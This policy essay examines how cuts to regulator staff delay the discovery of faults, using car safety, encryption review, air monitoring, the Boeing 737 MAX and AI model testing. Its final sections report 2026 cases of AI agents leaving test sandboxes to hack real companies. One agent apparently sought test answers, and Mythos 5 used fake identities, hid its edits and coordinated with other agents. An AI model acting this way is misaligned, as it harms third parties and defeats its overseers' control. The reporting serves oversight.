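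Checking systems in order finds faults sooner than picking them at random, because the office never checks one system twice before it has reached the others. With 20 checks a month, the average wait falls to about two and a half months, and no fault goes undetected for more than five. But companies can then predict when they will be checked.

Offices usually check the riskiest systems more often. Suppose 20 of the 100 systems cause 80% of the faults. An office with 15 checks a month does best to spend half of them on those 20 systems and half on the other 80. It then finds faults in 4.3 months on average, sooner than an office that makes 20 random checks a month. But faults in the 80 safer systems take an average of 10.7 months to find, and the plan depends on the office judging the risks correctly. If every system is equally likely to be faulty, the same plan takes 9.1 months on average,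 compared with 6.7 for 15 random checks a month.

### Cases in a queue

Many offices handle complaints or applications as they arrive rather than searching for problems. In the simplest model of such a queue, the average time from arrival to completion is 1/(capacity − arrivals). If nine cases arrive a month and the staff can handle ten, a case takes one month on average. If capacity falls by 5%, to 9.5, it takes two months. At 9.1 it takes ten, and below nine the backlog grows for as long as the shortage lasts.

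The delay rises so steeply because work comes in bursts. After a busy week, an office can catch up only with its spare capacity, and here a 5% cut removes half of that. The same percentage cut would barely affect an office that could handle 20 cases a month, raising its average delay from 2.8 days to 3.0, so supporters of staff cuts are right about offices of this kind.

The formula assumes that cases arrive at random, that some take far longer than others, that one team handles them in order, and that the queue has had time to settle. In practice, staff can work overtime or spend less time on each case, which may be how the FDA kept issuing device decisions at a steady rate.

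Handling urgent cases first shifts the delay to people whose cases are less urgent. Suppose three of the nine monthly cases are urgent and staff drop everything else for them. When capacity falls from 10 to 9.5 cases a month, the time to finish an urgent case rises from 4.3 days to 4.7, while the time for the other six rises from 1.4 months to 2.9. Tracking only the urgent cases would therefore miss most of the added delay.

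### Car defects before the cuts

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates car safety in the United States. Its work involves both searching for problems and working through a queue. Drivers send in complaints, and the agency's Office of Defects Investigation looks for patterns in them, opens investigations and presses carmakers to recall unsafe cars. In 2019 NHTSA received 75,267 complaints. About 32,000 needed a closer look, and the office opened 88 investigations. Carmakers often started a recall before the office opened an investigation.

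People can die when a problem is discovered late. By January 2023, ruptured airbag inflators made by Takata had killed 24 people in the United States and injured over 400.

The office was slow long before 2025. It aims to finish a preliminary evaluation, the first stage of an investigation, within 120 days and an engineering analysis, the second stage, within a year. In *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process*, the Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General (2023) examined 27 investigations from 2018 and 2019 and found that 26 had missed their targets. Preliminary evaluations had been open for an average of 617 days and engineering analyses for 1,001. Eleven of the 27 were still open when the auditors counted, so the final averages must be higher. Seven of eight investigations from 2021 were also late.

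All this happened while the office was growing. Staff in its investigating divisions and two supporting ones rose 63%, from 54 in 2016 to 88 in 2021, but the office opened about as many preliminary evaluations and engineering analyses a year as before. Staff told the auditors that they had limited resources and too many letters to answer, but they also cited slow approvals by managers, extensions for carmakers, and the time it took to word petition rejections tactfully. In one case, managers gave a carmaker more time without telling the investigator, who finished the paperwork for the extension four months after the carmaker's documents had been due.

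This is the best evidence that an agency can lose staff without finding problems later. If adding 34 people did not raise the number of investigations, losing 34 might not lower it. But the extra staff may have spent their time on complaints and on talks with carmakers that led to recalls without an investigation, and the auditors did not measure what would have happened without the extra staff. NHTSA thought the office needed more people and asked for 26 more posts there in its 2023 budget.

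The auditors also found that the office had not recorded a priority score for 41% of the potential defects in its records, including reports of fires, fuel leaks and child seats that came away from their bases. An office with a small staff needs those scores to concentrate on the worst risks. An earlier audit had reached similar conclusions after General Motors recalled millions of cars with faulty ignition switches. The earlier audit faulted the agency's data analysis and training as well as the size of its staff, according to Automotive Fleet's *DOT Audit Criticizes Federal Safety Investigations* (2015).

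### Fewer investigations in 2025

About 70 to 80 people, roughly a tenth of the staff, left NHTSA through buyouts and dismissals in February 2025, according to Engadget's *Elon Musk's DOGE reportedly cuts staff at agency*. Three of them worked in the Office of Automation Safety, which had about seven people to oversee self-driving cars from Waymo, Zoox and Tesla. The office was new, and several of its members were still on probation. One of the dismissed engineers said that very few people in the federal government had been able to judge the safety of Tesla's vehicles, and that this ability was now "almost nonexistent."

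Elon Musk ran both Tesla and the government's cost-cutting team, and he had accused NHTSA of holding back self-driving technology with its investigations and recalls. It is fair to suspect political pressure, but NHTSA lost the same capacity whatever the motive for the cuts.

NHTSA replied that it had kept the posts critical to its mission. The trade news site Just Auto, citing Reuters, reported that the agency had laid off 4% of its staff after growing by 30% under Joe Biden. The 4% excludes people who took buyouts. *Musk's DOGE is laying off workers at the auto safety agency* (Condon, 2025) quotes a statement that the agency was "still considerably larger today than it was four years ago".

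That was true in February 2025 but did not remain so. NHTSA had 790 employees at its peak in 2024 and 554 in January 2026, according to Legis1's *NHTSA Facing Implementation Backlog On Mandated Safety Rules* (2026). This 30% drop left it with fewer than the roughly 600 employees it had before it grew under Biden. The claim about critical posts is also hard to reconcile with the loss of three of the seven people who understood automated driving.

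Investigations fell by a larger percentage than staff. At a Senate hearing in 2026, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the committee that oversees NHTSA, said the agency had launched 41% fewer "recall investigations" in 2025 than in 2024 and blamed the cuts, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Warns Trump Administration Gutting of NHTSA Puts Americans at Risk*. She presumably meant investigations that can lead to a recall, not recall queries, which examine whether an earlier recall fixed the fault. NHTSA opened only four recall queries between March and November 2025, according to the law firm Sidley's *Open for Business*. Streetsblog's *How Trump's U.S. DOT Is Loosening Safety Rules* (2025) found a similar drop, with the agency opening 50% fewer defect investigations than in the same period under Biden.

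A drop in defects is the least convincing of the possible explanations. Most of the cars on American roads in 2025 had been there in 2024 too, with the same parts. Reinhart's *As Recalls Slow & Rulemaking Stalls* reports that recalls fell from 271 in the last quarter of 2024 to 222 in the first quarter of 2025. But recalls depend partly on pressure from investigators, so the fall may itself be a result of less investigation.

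A change of policy explains more of the drop in investigations than the staff cuts do. Reinhart, a law firm, counts four investigations opened by the new administration up to the end of March 2025, compared with 19 in the same quarter a year earlier. The administration took office on 20 January, so its count covers a slightly shorter period, but the drop is still far larger than losing a tenth of the staff late in the quarter could cause. Enforcement also fell elsewhere in the Transportation Department. Streetsblog reports that the department concluded 83% fewer cases against trucking and bus companies and started 58% fewer against pipeline operators.

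The law firm Foley called NHTSA's enforcement aggressive, counting more than 30 investigations that the agency had opened or upgraded since January 2025 with about a quarter fewer staff. That count includes upgrades, which move existing cases to the next stage, so it can be high even in a year when the agency opens few cases.

Staff losses probably still contributed, especially later in the year and in automated driving, where the work depended on so few people. But the counts don't show how much each cause contributed, or how late the agency discovers a defect. To measure that delay, a researcher would have to compare the date of the first complaints about a defect with the date of the recall, before and after the cuts. Owners also wait after a defect is discovered. For nearly half the vehicles recalled from 2021 to 2025, they waited more than two months for the carmaker to have a final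 remedy, according to NHTSA's *2025 annual recalls report* (2026).

The link between staff and oversight is clearer at the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after American nuclear weapons and materials. GAO found that staff reductions had led the agency to cut back its oversight of nuclear material security (Newhouse, 2026, *Oversight of nuclear material security cut back due to civil service reductions*).

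Auditors have also lost staff. Between the end of 2024 and mid-2026, the average inspector general's office in a Cabinet department shrank by 19%, and these offices were publishing fewer reports (Newhouse, 2026, *Inspectors general are conducting fewer oversight reports after 18 months of upheaval*). The public knows about the 617-day investigations only because an inspector general had enough staff to do an audit, so any new delays at NHTSA may take longer to come to light.

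### NIST's shorter queue for encryption products

NIST and its Canadian partner check the encryption in commercial products before their governments rely on it. The backlog fell from nearly two years in 2020 to about six months by early 2026, even though the NIST laboratory responsible had lost almost a quarter of its staff.

This was possible because outside laboratories test each product first, and NIST then reviews the results against a published standard. Until recently, junior NIST staff did this review by reading hundreds of pages of certificates and technical documents, many of them in unsearchable files. CyberScoop reports that NIST has been turning to automation and simpler procedures, but does not say how much each contributed. Most of the improvement may also have come before the losses, which occurred in the last of the five years.

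The process is still slow. The 30 most recent projects took 348 days on average, while NIST aims to finish projects in days. The average is longer than the current backlog, presumably because it covers the whole project and recently finished products joined when the queue was longer.

David Hawes, who manages the programme, said that the progress came "in spite of the loss", and that the queue would be much shorter if those people had stayed. He gave no figure, but he may be right, because a few extra reviewers can greatly shorten the time needed to clear a backlog. A hypothetical team that completes ten reviews a month while eight new products arrive shortens its queue by two a month, and needs two and a half years to clear a backlog of 60. With a fifth more output, it would complete twelve reviews a month, shorten the queue by four, and finish in half the time.

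Hawes also thought further automation would be hard with his current staff, because someone has to build the new system while the others keep up with the old work. The delay matters more than usual now because NIST plans to phase out older encryption such as RSA by 2030, and federal agencies need approved products to replace it.

Discovering car defects is harder to speed up in this way. A company that wants its encryption approved brings the product to NIST, pays a laboratory to test it, and supplies whatever is missing, whereas nobody applies to have a defect discovered. Software can sort complaints, but an engineer has to recognise that a few of them, worded differently and from different states, describe a fault nobody has seen before.

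### Cleaner air on the days when monitors run

In both models, companies behave the same whether or not anyone is checking. The economist Eric Zou tested that assumption by studying American air pollution.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits fine particles in the air and uses more than 1,200 monitoring sites to decide which counties comply. A county that fails faces stricter permits for its factories and can lose federal money for roads. Many of the monitors use filters that someone has to collect and take to a laboratory, and running a site every day costs about $41,000 a year, compared with $21,000 for one day in six. To save money, the EPA allows many sites to measure only one day in six, and 42% of monitors did so from 2001 to 2013. This saved about $12 million a year, and the whole network cost $48 million. The EPA publishes the calendar in advance, so anyone can look up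 which days will be measured.

Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used NASA satellite data to measure pollution on the five unmonitored days in each six-day cycle. The satellite passes over each area at about 10:30 every morning and records how much sunlight the particles in the air absorb and scatter. Weather and traffic do not follow a six-day cycle, so a difference between monitored and unmonitored days should come from the monitoring.

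Over the 13 years, the satellite detected 1.6% less particle pollution on monitored days, about the same as the usual difference between weekdays and weekends. The five unmonitored days did not differ significantly from one another. Zou found no gap around sites that measured every day, and the gap disappeared around sites that closed. These checks make coincidence unlikely.

The gap averaged only 1.6%, but it varied with a county's recent pollution. It was more than 7% when pollution had been close to the legal limit, and almost zero when the same county had recently had clean air. In other words, polluters held back when a bad reading could have had consequences for the county.

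A 7% gap can hide a violation. Suppose a county's true average is 15.5 micrograms per cubic metre and the limit is 15. If its air is 7% cleaner on monitored days, the monitors will record an average of about 14.6 and the county will pass. This example assumes that the gap at ground level matches the one the satellite measured through the whole column of air. More years of the same schedule would not reveal the violation, because every year would have the same error. The office may therefore never find the fault, whereas in the random-check model it eventually does.

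Zou could not see which factories cut back, but he found that cities were 10% more likely to issue an air quality warning, which asks residents to pollute less, on monitored days. Local governments, which bear the penalties, therefore seem to have played a part in the cuts. Large gaps in pollution between monitored and unmonitored days were also more likely in areas with many makers of wood products, a dirty industry that often runs below full capacity and can easily slow down for a day.

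*What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) tests whether local governments skip air quality measurements when they forecast bad air, using their public warnings as evidence of those forecasts. Skipping is possible because EPA rules allow some missing readings.

A budget cut that reduces the number of checks does more damage if companies can predict the ones that remain. An office with few staff should therefore keep its schedule secret or random. The EPA chose a fixed calendar partly because a random one would have cost more to run.

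AI developers know even more about the testing schedule than the counties did. A company hands over its model for pre-deployment testing, so it knows which version the government is testing and when. It can also train the model on public test questions. CAISI used both public and unpublished tests on the Chinese model GLM-5.2. On a public set of programming problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 87%. On an unpublished programming test that the centre had written, they scored 42% and 61%. GLM-5.2 reached 86% of the American model's score on the public test but only 69% on the unpublished one. The two tests cover different skills, so familiarity with the public questions may explain only part of the difference. An agency can look for such a difference only if it has people to write new tests.

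### A month to test a model, a month until the next

The American centre's assessments of Chinese models give the clearest dates for measuring how long a government takes to evaluate a new AI model. The developers of these models publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

| Model | Release | Assessment published | Days after release | Could people already download it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
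| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | 12 December 2025 | 36 | Yes |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | 17 July 2026 | 31 | Yes |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 23 July 2026 (preliminary) | 7 | No, due by 27 July |
| GLM-5.3 | 14 August 2026 | 17 September 2026 | 34 | Yes, for about three weeks |

Most of the dates come from NIST. The last two for GLM-5.3 come from Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) and from *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Axios reported that the developer, Z.ai, would hold back the weights for two weeks.

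A full assessment took about a month, and in the summer of 2026 a new leading Chinese model came out about every month. The centre published its findings on GLM-5.2 one day after Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which proved better at cyber tasks. The report was still useful because nobody could download Kimi K3 for about another ten days, but GLM-5.2 was soon no longer the best Chinese model available.

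A month is quick compared with other regulators. NHTSA gives itself four months for the first stage of an investigation and usually takes far longer. Some of the month is spent on work that readers never see. For GLM-5.2, the centre downloaded the model and ran it on its own rented servers, then repeated two of the developer's published tests to check that it had set the model up correctly. It also found that mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommends. The centre then took the last nine of the 31 days to publish the finished assessment.

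The American and British institutes beat the monthly pace by working together on Kimi K3 and publishing in a week, but their assessment was limited. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only cyber skills. CAISI's estimate of the model's overall cyber ability has a wider margin of error than its estimates for other models because it rests on one benchmark with 41 tasks. The testers also tried the model on a simulated company network, where it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

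Three weeks earlier, the centre had tested GLM-5.2 on nine capability benchmarks, as well as for hijacking and safeguards. If Kimi K3 answers sensitive biology questions as readily as GLM-5.2 did, a week of cyber tests could not have revealed it. The two institutes attribute the narrow selection of tests to the way Kimi K3 was hosted and do not mention a staff shortage. But an understaffed agency would have to choose which tests to run on every model, and could keep publishing on schedule by testing less, much as the Department of Agriculture's crop forecasters expected to publish shorter reports on time.

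The American centre took 36 days in late 2025 and 34 in the late summer of 2026, so the dates do not show it getting slower. But four assessments are too few to show a trend, and they exclude models that the centre did not test or tested in secret. If nobody in government examines a model, the delay lasts until something goes wrong or an outsider reports a problem.

Whether a month is fast enough depends on how soon the information becomes useless. Once people have downloaded a model, the developer cannot take it back, so an assessment that comes afterwards can only help others defend themselves. Only the Kimi K3 assessment came out before that point. GLM-5.3 had been available to download for about three weeks when the centre confirmed that it was the most capable downloadable model at cyber tasks. Fasano and colleagues, who work for Z.ai's competitor Anthropic, later found that simple techniques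 got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests.

Prompt government testing of the closed American models gives defenders an earlier warning, because downloadable models reach the same level some months later. The AI Security Institute put this lag at four to seven months for cyber skills in the summer of 2026, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. An evaluation that takes one month leaves banks, hospitals and software companies three to six months to fix their systems. If staff losses stretched the evaluation to three months, these organizations would have one to four months.

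## What happens when regulators depend on companies' own data and tests?

An agency that cannot run enough tests can ask companies for theirs. This costs the government little, and companies usually know far more about their products than inspectors do. A carmaker has the engineering drawings, the warranty claims and, for newer cars, a data link to each vehicle. An AI developer has records of what its models did in training and testing. But companies can also choose which data to pass on.

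### When companies share bad news

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that a company will reveal everything it knows about its product, good or bad, if outsiders can check its claims well enough to rule out lying and if they treat silence as bad news.

Suppose 100 developers each run the same safety test on a model, and their scores range evenly from 0 to 100. If nobody published, customers would assume that each model scored 50, the average. Developers with higher scores would then publish to set themselves apart. Customers would realise that the rest scored between 0 and 50 and assume 25, so everyone above 25 would publish too. This would continue until customers assumed that any unpublished score was about zero, by which point nearly every developer would have published without a regulator requiring it.

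Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that the result fails when outsiders cannot tell whether a company has the information, because a company with a bad score can then pass for one that never ran the test. Suppose only 75 of the 100 developers ran it, and nobody outside knows which. Customers expect the 25 untested models to average 50. Tested developers that scored below 33 now do better by keeping quiet. There are 25 of them, with an average score of about 17. Customers cannot distinguish them from the untested developers, so they expect a silent developer's model to score 33, the average for all 50.

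If 96 of the 100 companies had run the test, 16 companies would stay silent instead of 25, because only those scoring below 17 would withhold their results. So a government can get companies to disclose more just by finding out which tests they have run, before it sees any scores. To do this, it needs officials who know which tests a careful developer would run.

Companies sometimes withhold information for good reasons, such as protecting trade secrets. A government can address this by accepting their reports in confidence, provided it has staff with the expertise to understand the reports.

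### Checks and penalties

A company can expect to lose more than it gains by hiding a problem if the chance of getting caught, multiplied by the penalty, exceeds the gain. If an agency catches 30% of the companies that hide problems, the penalty has to be more than 3.3 times the gain. If the agency loses inspectors and catches only 10%, the penalty has to be more than ten times the gain.

Legislators seldom raise fines sharply because an agency has lost staff, and many fines have a legal maximum. In 2025 NHTSA could fine a company at most about $139 million for a related series of violations. That fine alone would have deterred a carmaker from hiding a defect to save $100 million only if the chance of detection was above 72%. This calculation leaves out lawsuits, which can cost carmakers far more, and the conscience of engineers, most of whom don't want to cause deaths.

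Penalties can also backfire. If regulators penalize a company for what it finds in testing, rather than for hiding it, the company has a reason to stop testing. It is safer to punish concealment and be lenient with companies that report promptly.

Under a voluntary agreement, the legal penalty for hiding something is zero, so by this formula no amount of checking makes honesty the better choice. A company that hides something still risks bad publicity, lost customers and a stricter law from an angry legislature. These consequences can be serious for a company that sells to banks and ministries, but they only follow if somebody finds out, and officials cannot increase them to make up for a shortage of inspectors.

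### The Boeing 737 MAX

A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019. The two accidents killed 346 people. In both, a wrong reading from one sensor triggered flight-control software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, delegates checks to manufacturers' employees, who stay on the company's payroll while they approve designs for the government. Boeing applied to certify the 737 MAX in 2012. According to 2020 and 2021 reports by the Transportation Department's inspector general, the FAA at first delegated 28 of 87 certification plans to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91.

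Boeing had meanwhile redesigned MCAS. The early version worked only at high speed, needed two kinds of reading to activate, and could move the horizontal tail by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016, after flight tests, Boeing extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail by 2.5 degrees. Boeing also dropped one of the two triggers, so a single sensor that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air could now activate the system.

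The FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change to MCAS, but key certification engineers and the people who decide how much training pilots need told the inspector general that they did not. Boeing had not sent the agency certification documents describing the change. FAA engineers first examined MCAS in detail in January 2019, after the first crash.

Boeing assumed in its safety assessment that pilots would recognise an unwanted MCAS activation and respond within about four seconds. In its final report of September 2020, the US House transportation committee found that one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator in 2012 and judged the result catastrophic. At least four of the Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew this and did not tell the agency. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of the authorised employees who answered said they perceived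 possible undue pressure.

Boeing had a large financial interest in how the FAA ruled on training. It wanted pilots of older 737s to switch to the MAX without simulator training, and had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if simulator training proved necessary. In 2016 Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the agency agreed. That November he noticed in a simulator that MCAS was now active at low speed, and told a colleague but not the FAA. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for training, and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, including a criminal penalty of $243.6 million. A jury acquitted the chief technical pilot in 2022, after his lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the change to MCAS.

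The FAA's lack of expertise was part of the problem. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of American and foreign aviation authorities, concluded in 2019 that the agency knew too little about MCAS to assess it independently. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had about 45 people, roughly half of them engineers, while about 1,500 Boeing employees worked in the delegated system. The panel recommended reviewing whether the office had enough experienced specialists. An engineer with the time and background to study the design might have asked why one sensor could control such a powerful system.

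More engineers at the FAA would not have revealed a simulator result that Boeing kept to itself, though. Boeing was responsible for that, and for the silence of its technical pilots. Boeing and the FAA share responsibility for how the redesign was handled, because Boeing didn't document it for the FAA, but part of the FAA knew and didn't tell the rest.

Neither explanation fits the FAA's decision between the crashes, which was wrong even though the agency's own staff had given it the estimate it needed. In December 2018 FAA analysts estimated that the MAX would have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the software. The agency had already warned pilots. It judged that this was enough for the time being and let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on a fix.

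### The case for delegation

Congress had allowed the aviation regulator to delegate checks to private individuals since the middle of the twentieth century, and by 1993 the FAA was delegating more than 90% of certification work, according to GAO. US airlines had no fatal passenger accident between February 2009 and April 2018. Good pilots and maintenance also contributed to that record, but it would be hard to explain if delegation were reckless in itself.

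Delegation also saves money. Daniel Elwell, the FAA's acting head, told the Senate in March 2019 that doing all the work in-house would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion a year. Even with the money, the agency would have had to hire many of those employees from the companies it regulates, and their knowledge of current designs would have gone out of date. A committee appointed by the transportation secretary endorsed delegation in January 2020. Congress also kept delegation when it reformed certification that December, but it gave the FAA more control over which company employees act on the agency's behalf and required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information.

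A regulator that delegates still needs expert officials to decide what not to delegate. The FAA kept 12 of 91 plans. Choosing the right 12 takes people who understand the whole aircraft well enough to see that an obscure addition to the flight controls should be among them. A regulator that uses delegation to replace these experts will not know when it has delegated too much.

### Crash reports from automated vehicles

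NHTSA has the legal power to demand data. Since June 2021, its standing order has required carmakers and operators to report certain crashes in which an automated system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. The order covers both automated driving, in which nobody has to watch the road, and driver assistance, in which the driver must supervise.

The first results from carmakers' crash reports to NHTSA, in June 2022, covered about ten months and 392 crashes of cars with driver assistance. Tesla had reported 273 of them, Honda 90 and Subaru 10. These counts depended partly on how each company learned of crashes, so Tesla's higher total does not show that its system was the most dangerous. Tesla's cars send data to the company over a mobile connection, so it learned of many crashes within minutes. Other carmakers often found out only when an owner complained or a lawyer wrote to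 them, and never heard of some crashes at all. NHTSA warned against using the counts to compare companies.

Suppose one company's cars have 100 crashes and it detects 90% of them, while another's have 200 and it detects 20%. The first reports 90 crashes and the second reports 40. The second company looks more than twice as safe although its cars had twice as many crashes, and neither company has broken the rules. Dividing by miles driven, which the order does not require carmakers to supply, would not correct this.

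A regulator could estimate how many crashes are missing from the companies' reports by comparing them with a sample of police records. If the police recorded 50 crashes involving the second company's system and the company had reported 10 of them, its detection rate would be about 20%. Police officers often don't know whether a system was on, so investigators would have to examine each car or its data. NHTSA has lost much of the staff who could do that.

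In early 2025, Tesla disliked the crash-reporting order and safety groups feared the new administration would abolish it, as Condon reported at the time. The Transportation Department kept the order but relaxed it from 16 June 2025. Companies got five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes. They no longer had to report a driver-assistance crash merely because a car was towed, and the department set a threshold of $1,000 in property damage for minor crashes in automated driving. The department wanted to spare companies paperwork on trivial incidents, which is reasonable because investigators learn little from a scraped bumper. But the change makes it harder to compare crash counts from before and after June 2025, since any drop in reports may be partly due to the new rules.

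Companies can also leave important facts out of their reports to regulators. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi struck her, stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA did not mention the dragging. It later paid a civil penalty of $1.5 million and a criminal fine of $500,000, small sums for a company spending hundreds of millions of dollars a quarter. California's suspension of its driverless permits, three weeks after the crash, hurt Cruise far more. The threat of losing a permit can make up for small fines, but only where a company needs a permit to operate.

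### Voluntary commitments by AI companies

No American developer needs a federal permit to release an AI model, and even the status of the voluntary testing agreements can be hard to follow. The Commerce Department's announcement of the May 2026 agreements later disappeared from its website, according to Fortune (2026).

On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed another accord at the White House. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that each company promised robust internal controls, an independent external auditor to assess them, and a board committee to review the auditor's findings. Trump called the accord "morally binding", suggested that a committee of about ten people would watch over it, and said that within days he would name someone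 to oversee it. The accord states that it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time.

Nearly six weeks later, the administration still had not said how it would monitor the companies, according to ABC News. Without monitoring, the government itself has almost no chance of catching a company that breaks its commitments, and the accord names no penalty. The external auditor might make up for part of this. Public companies have had outside auditors check their accounts for generations, and executives don't like explaining a critical report to their board. But an auditor can examine only what the company shows it, and a company that chooses its own auditor can pick a lenient one.

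The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that AI safety claims still rest entirely on tests by the companies or by firms they have picked. "Entirely" is too strong, since the British and American institutes also test models, but it is a fair description of the many claims that neither institute has had the time or access to check.

Some states have binding rules. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days and sets fines of up to $1 million per violation. If the state caught one hidden incident in ten, the maximum fine would deter a company only when hiding the incident gained it less than $100,000, which is very little for a company with billions in revenue. The law also defines critical safety incidents narrowly, mostly as those involving death,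 injury or a catastrophic risk. If a model broke into another company's computers during a test without hurting anybody, the developer would probably not have to report it.

### The intrusions of 2026

In 2026, models from four developers broke into real systems during tests of their hacking skills. The table shows how long it took the people responsible, and then the public, to find out.

| Whose test | Intrusion | Company or institute learned of it | Public learned of it |
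|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 11–13 July | 19–20 July | 21 July, from the company |
| Anthropic, three cases | From April | 24 July | 30 July, from the company |
| Anthropic, fourth case | January | August | September, from the company |
| Meta | Unclear | Unclear | 5 August, from the company |
| Google | May | Late July | 18 September, after press inquiries |
| UK AISI, on models from Anthropic and OpenAI | 25–28 July | 28 July | 4 August, from the institute |

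OpenAI's incident was the most dramatic. Its agents escaped from an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to get the test answers. OpenAI says Hugging Face's systems were compromised between 11 and 13 July and that it first became suspicious on 19 July. It told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July. Hugging Face had already detected and stopped the activity, according to SiliconANGLE, so OpenAI probably couldn't have kept the incident quiet for long.

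OpenAI published a fuller account on 26 August, alongside reports by two outside firms. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI, including credentials for its security monitoring. The company still left out some details, according to Forlini (2026).

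The other developers checked for problems, or heard of them from a contractor, after OpenAI's announcement. On 23 July Anthropic began to search 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Within a day it had found three intrusions, which it describes in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Claude had been instructed to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional company and told that it had no internet connection. It did have one, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the security firm that had built the tests.

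In the first case, which covered four runs, Claude attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional one and got into a database of customer or production records. In the second, it published a malicious program in a public software library, and 15 real systems installed it within about an hour. In the third, it scanned roughly 9,000 targets, broke into one company's application, and stopped when it concluded that the company was real. Anthropic reached two of the three victims before publishing its report, and neither had noticed anything.

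Meta's case became public a week later. CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing* (2026) presents it as a disclosure by Meta, while ABC7 San Francisco's *Meta says AI model hacked into another company's systems during cybersecurity testing* (2026) reports that a spokesperson confirmed it. It isn't clear how far Meta volunteered the news.

In late July, Irregular told Google that the Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May, once by guessing passwords and twice with login details left in public code. Google did not volunteer this information, and the public learned of it in September, after the Wall Street Journal asked. *Google Gemini hacked three companies in first known AI 'breakout'* (Senjo, 2026) reports that Google said the matter did not warrant disclosure because Gemini did no damage and withdrew after detecting its mistake. *Gemini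 hacked three companies during security tests* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that Google did notify the victims and change its procedures.

Google's silence fits Dye's argument closely. Outsiders couldn't tell whether Google had found any intrusions or had even looked, so its silence wasn't clearly bad news, even though three rivals had admitted to similar intrusions by early August. A regulator with the power to ask all developers whether they had searched their test records, and what they had found, would have removed that uncertainty in July.

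### The British institute's incident

UK AISI's incident was in a sense also a self-report, because it happened during the institute's own test. The institute was comparing two simulated networks, using seven models and 122 runs. It had deliberately left the internet connection open, as it usually did then, and had switched off the developers' misuse filters. On the morning of 28 July, its security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run within an hour. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unauthorised actions in ten runs, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

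In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also left messages offering to work with other agents on the same task, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left. The maintainer refused the code, and the institute has found no resulting harm.

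Anthropic's disclosures alone would have given a milder picture of the same model. In September Anthropic wrote that in its four cases Claude had never tried to hide what it had done or to coordinate with other agents, but both happened in the British test. The second tester was valuable because its conditions were different. Anthropic's models thought they had no internet connection, while the institute's had one by design. A modest number of runs was enough to reveal the behaviour. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine affected runs out of the 43 with Mythos 5.

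However, the institute could not have found the companies' intrusions, because it sees only the tests it runs, not those that developers and their contractors run among themselves. Its own detection was also partly luck. Nobody was watching the agents as they worked, and the alarm came afterwards from general security monitoring. If the agent had used an ordinary connection instead of Tor, days or weeks might have passed before anyone read the transcripts.

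Reports from victims would have been a third source, and a poor one. Hugging Face, a technology company with a capable security team, noticed, but the two organisations that Anthropic reached had not.

Nobody was in a position to connect the cases early. Anthropic's first intrusion dates from January and Google's from May, and Irregular had built or run the tests in both cases. If Anthropic had found the January case immediately and reported it to a body that dealt with all the developers, that body could have told the others to check their internet connections months before the later cases happened. A government office could do this with a few people, but they would have to recognise a misconfigured test as a problem that other companies might share.

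### How much the companies' own disclosures are worth

Defenders of the companies can point out that almost everything known about these intrusions comes from the companies. After the fourth case turned up, Anthropic did what no government could have done: it ran an automated scan of some 481 million transcripts, then had Claude examine the 9.2 million flagged. It found nothing else as serious. Anthropic also published the transcript of the worst run and gave METR, an independent evaluator, wide access to its records and staff.

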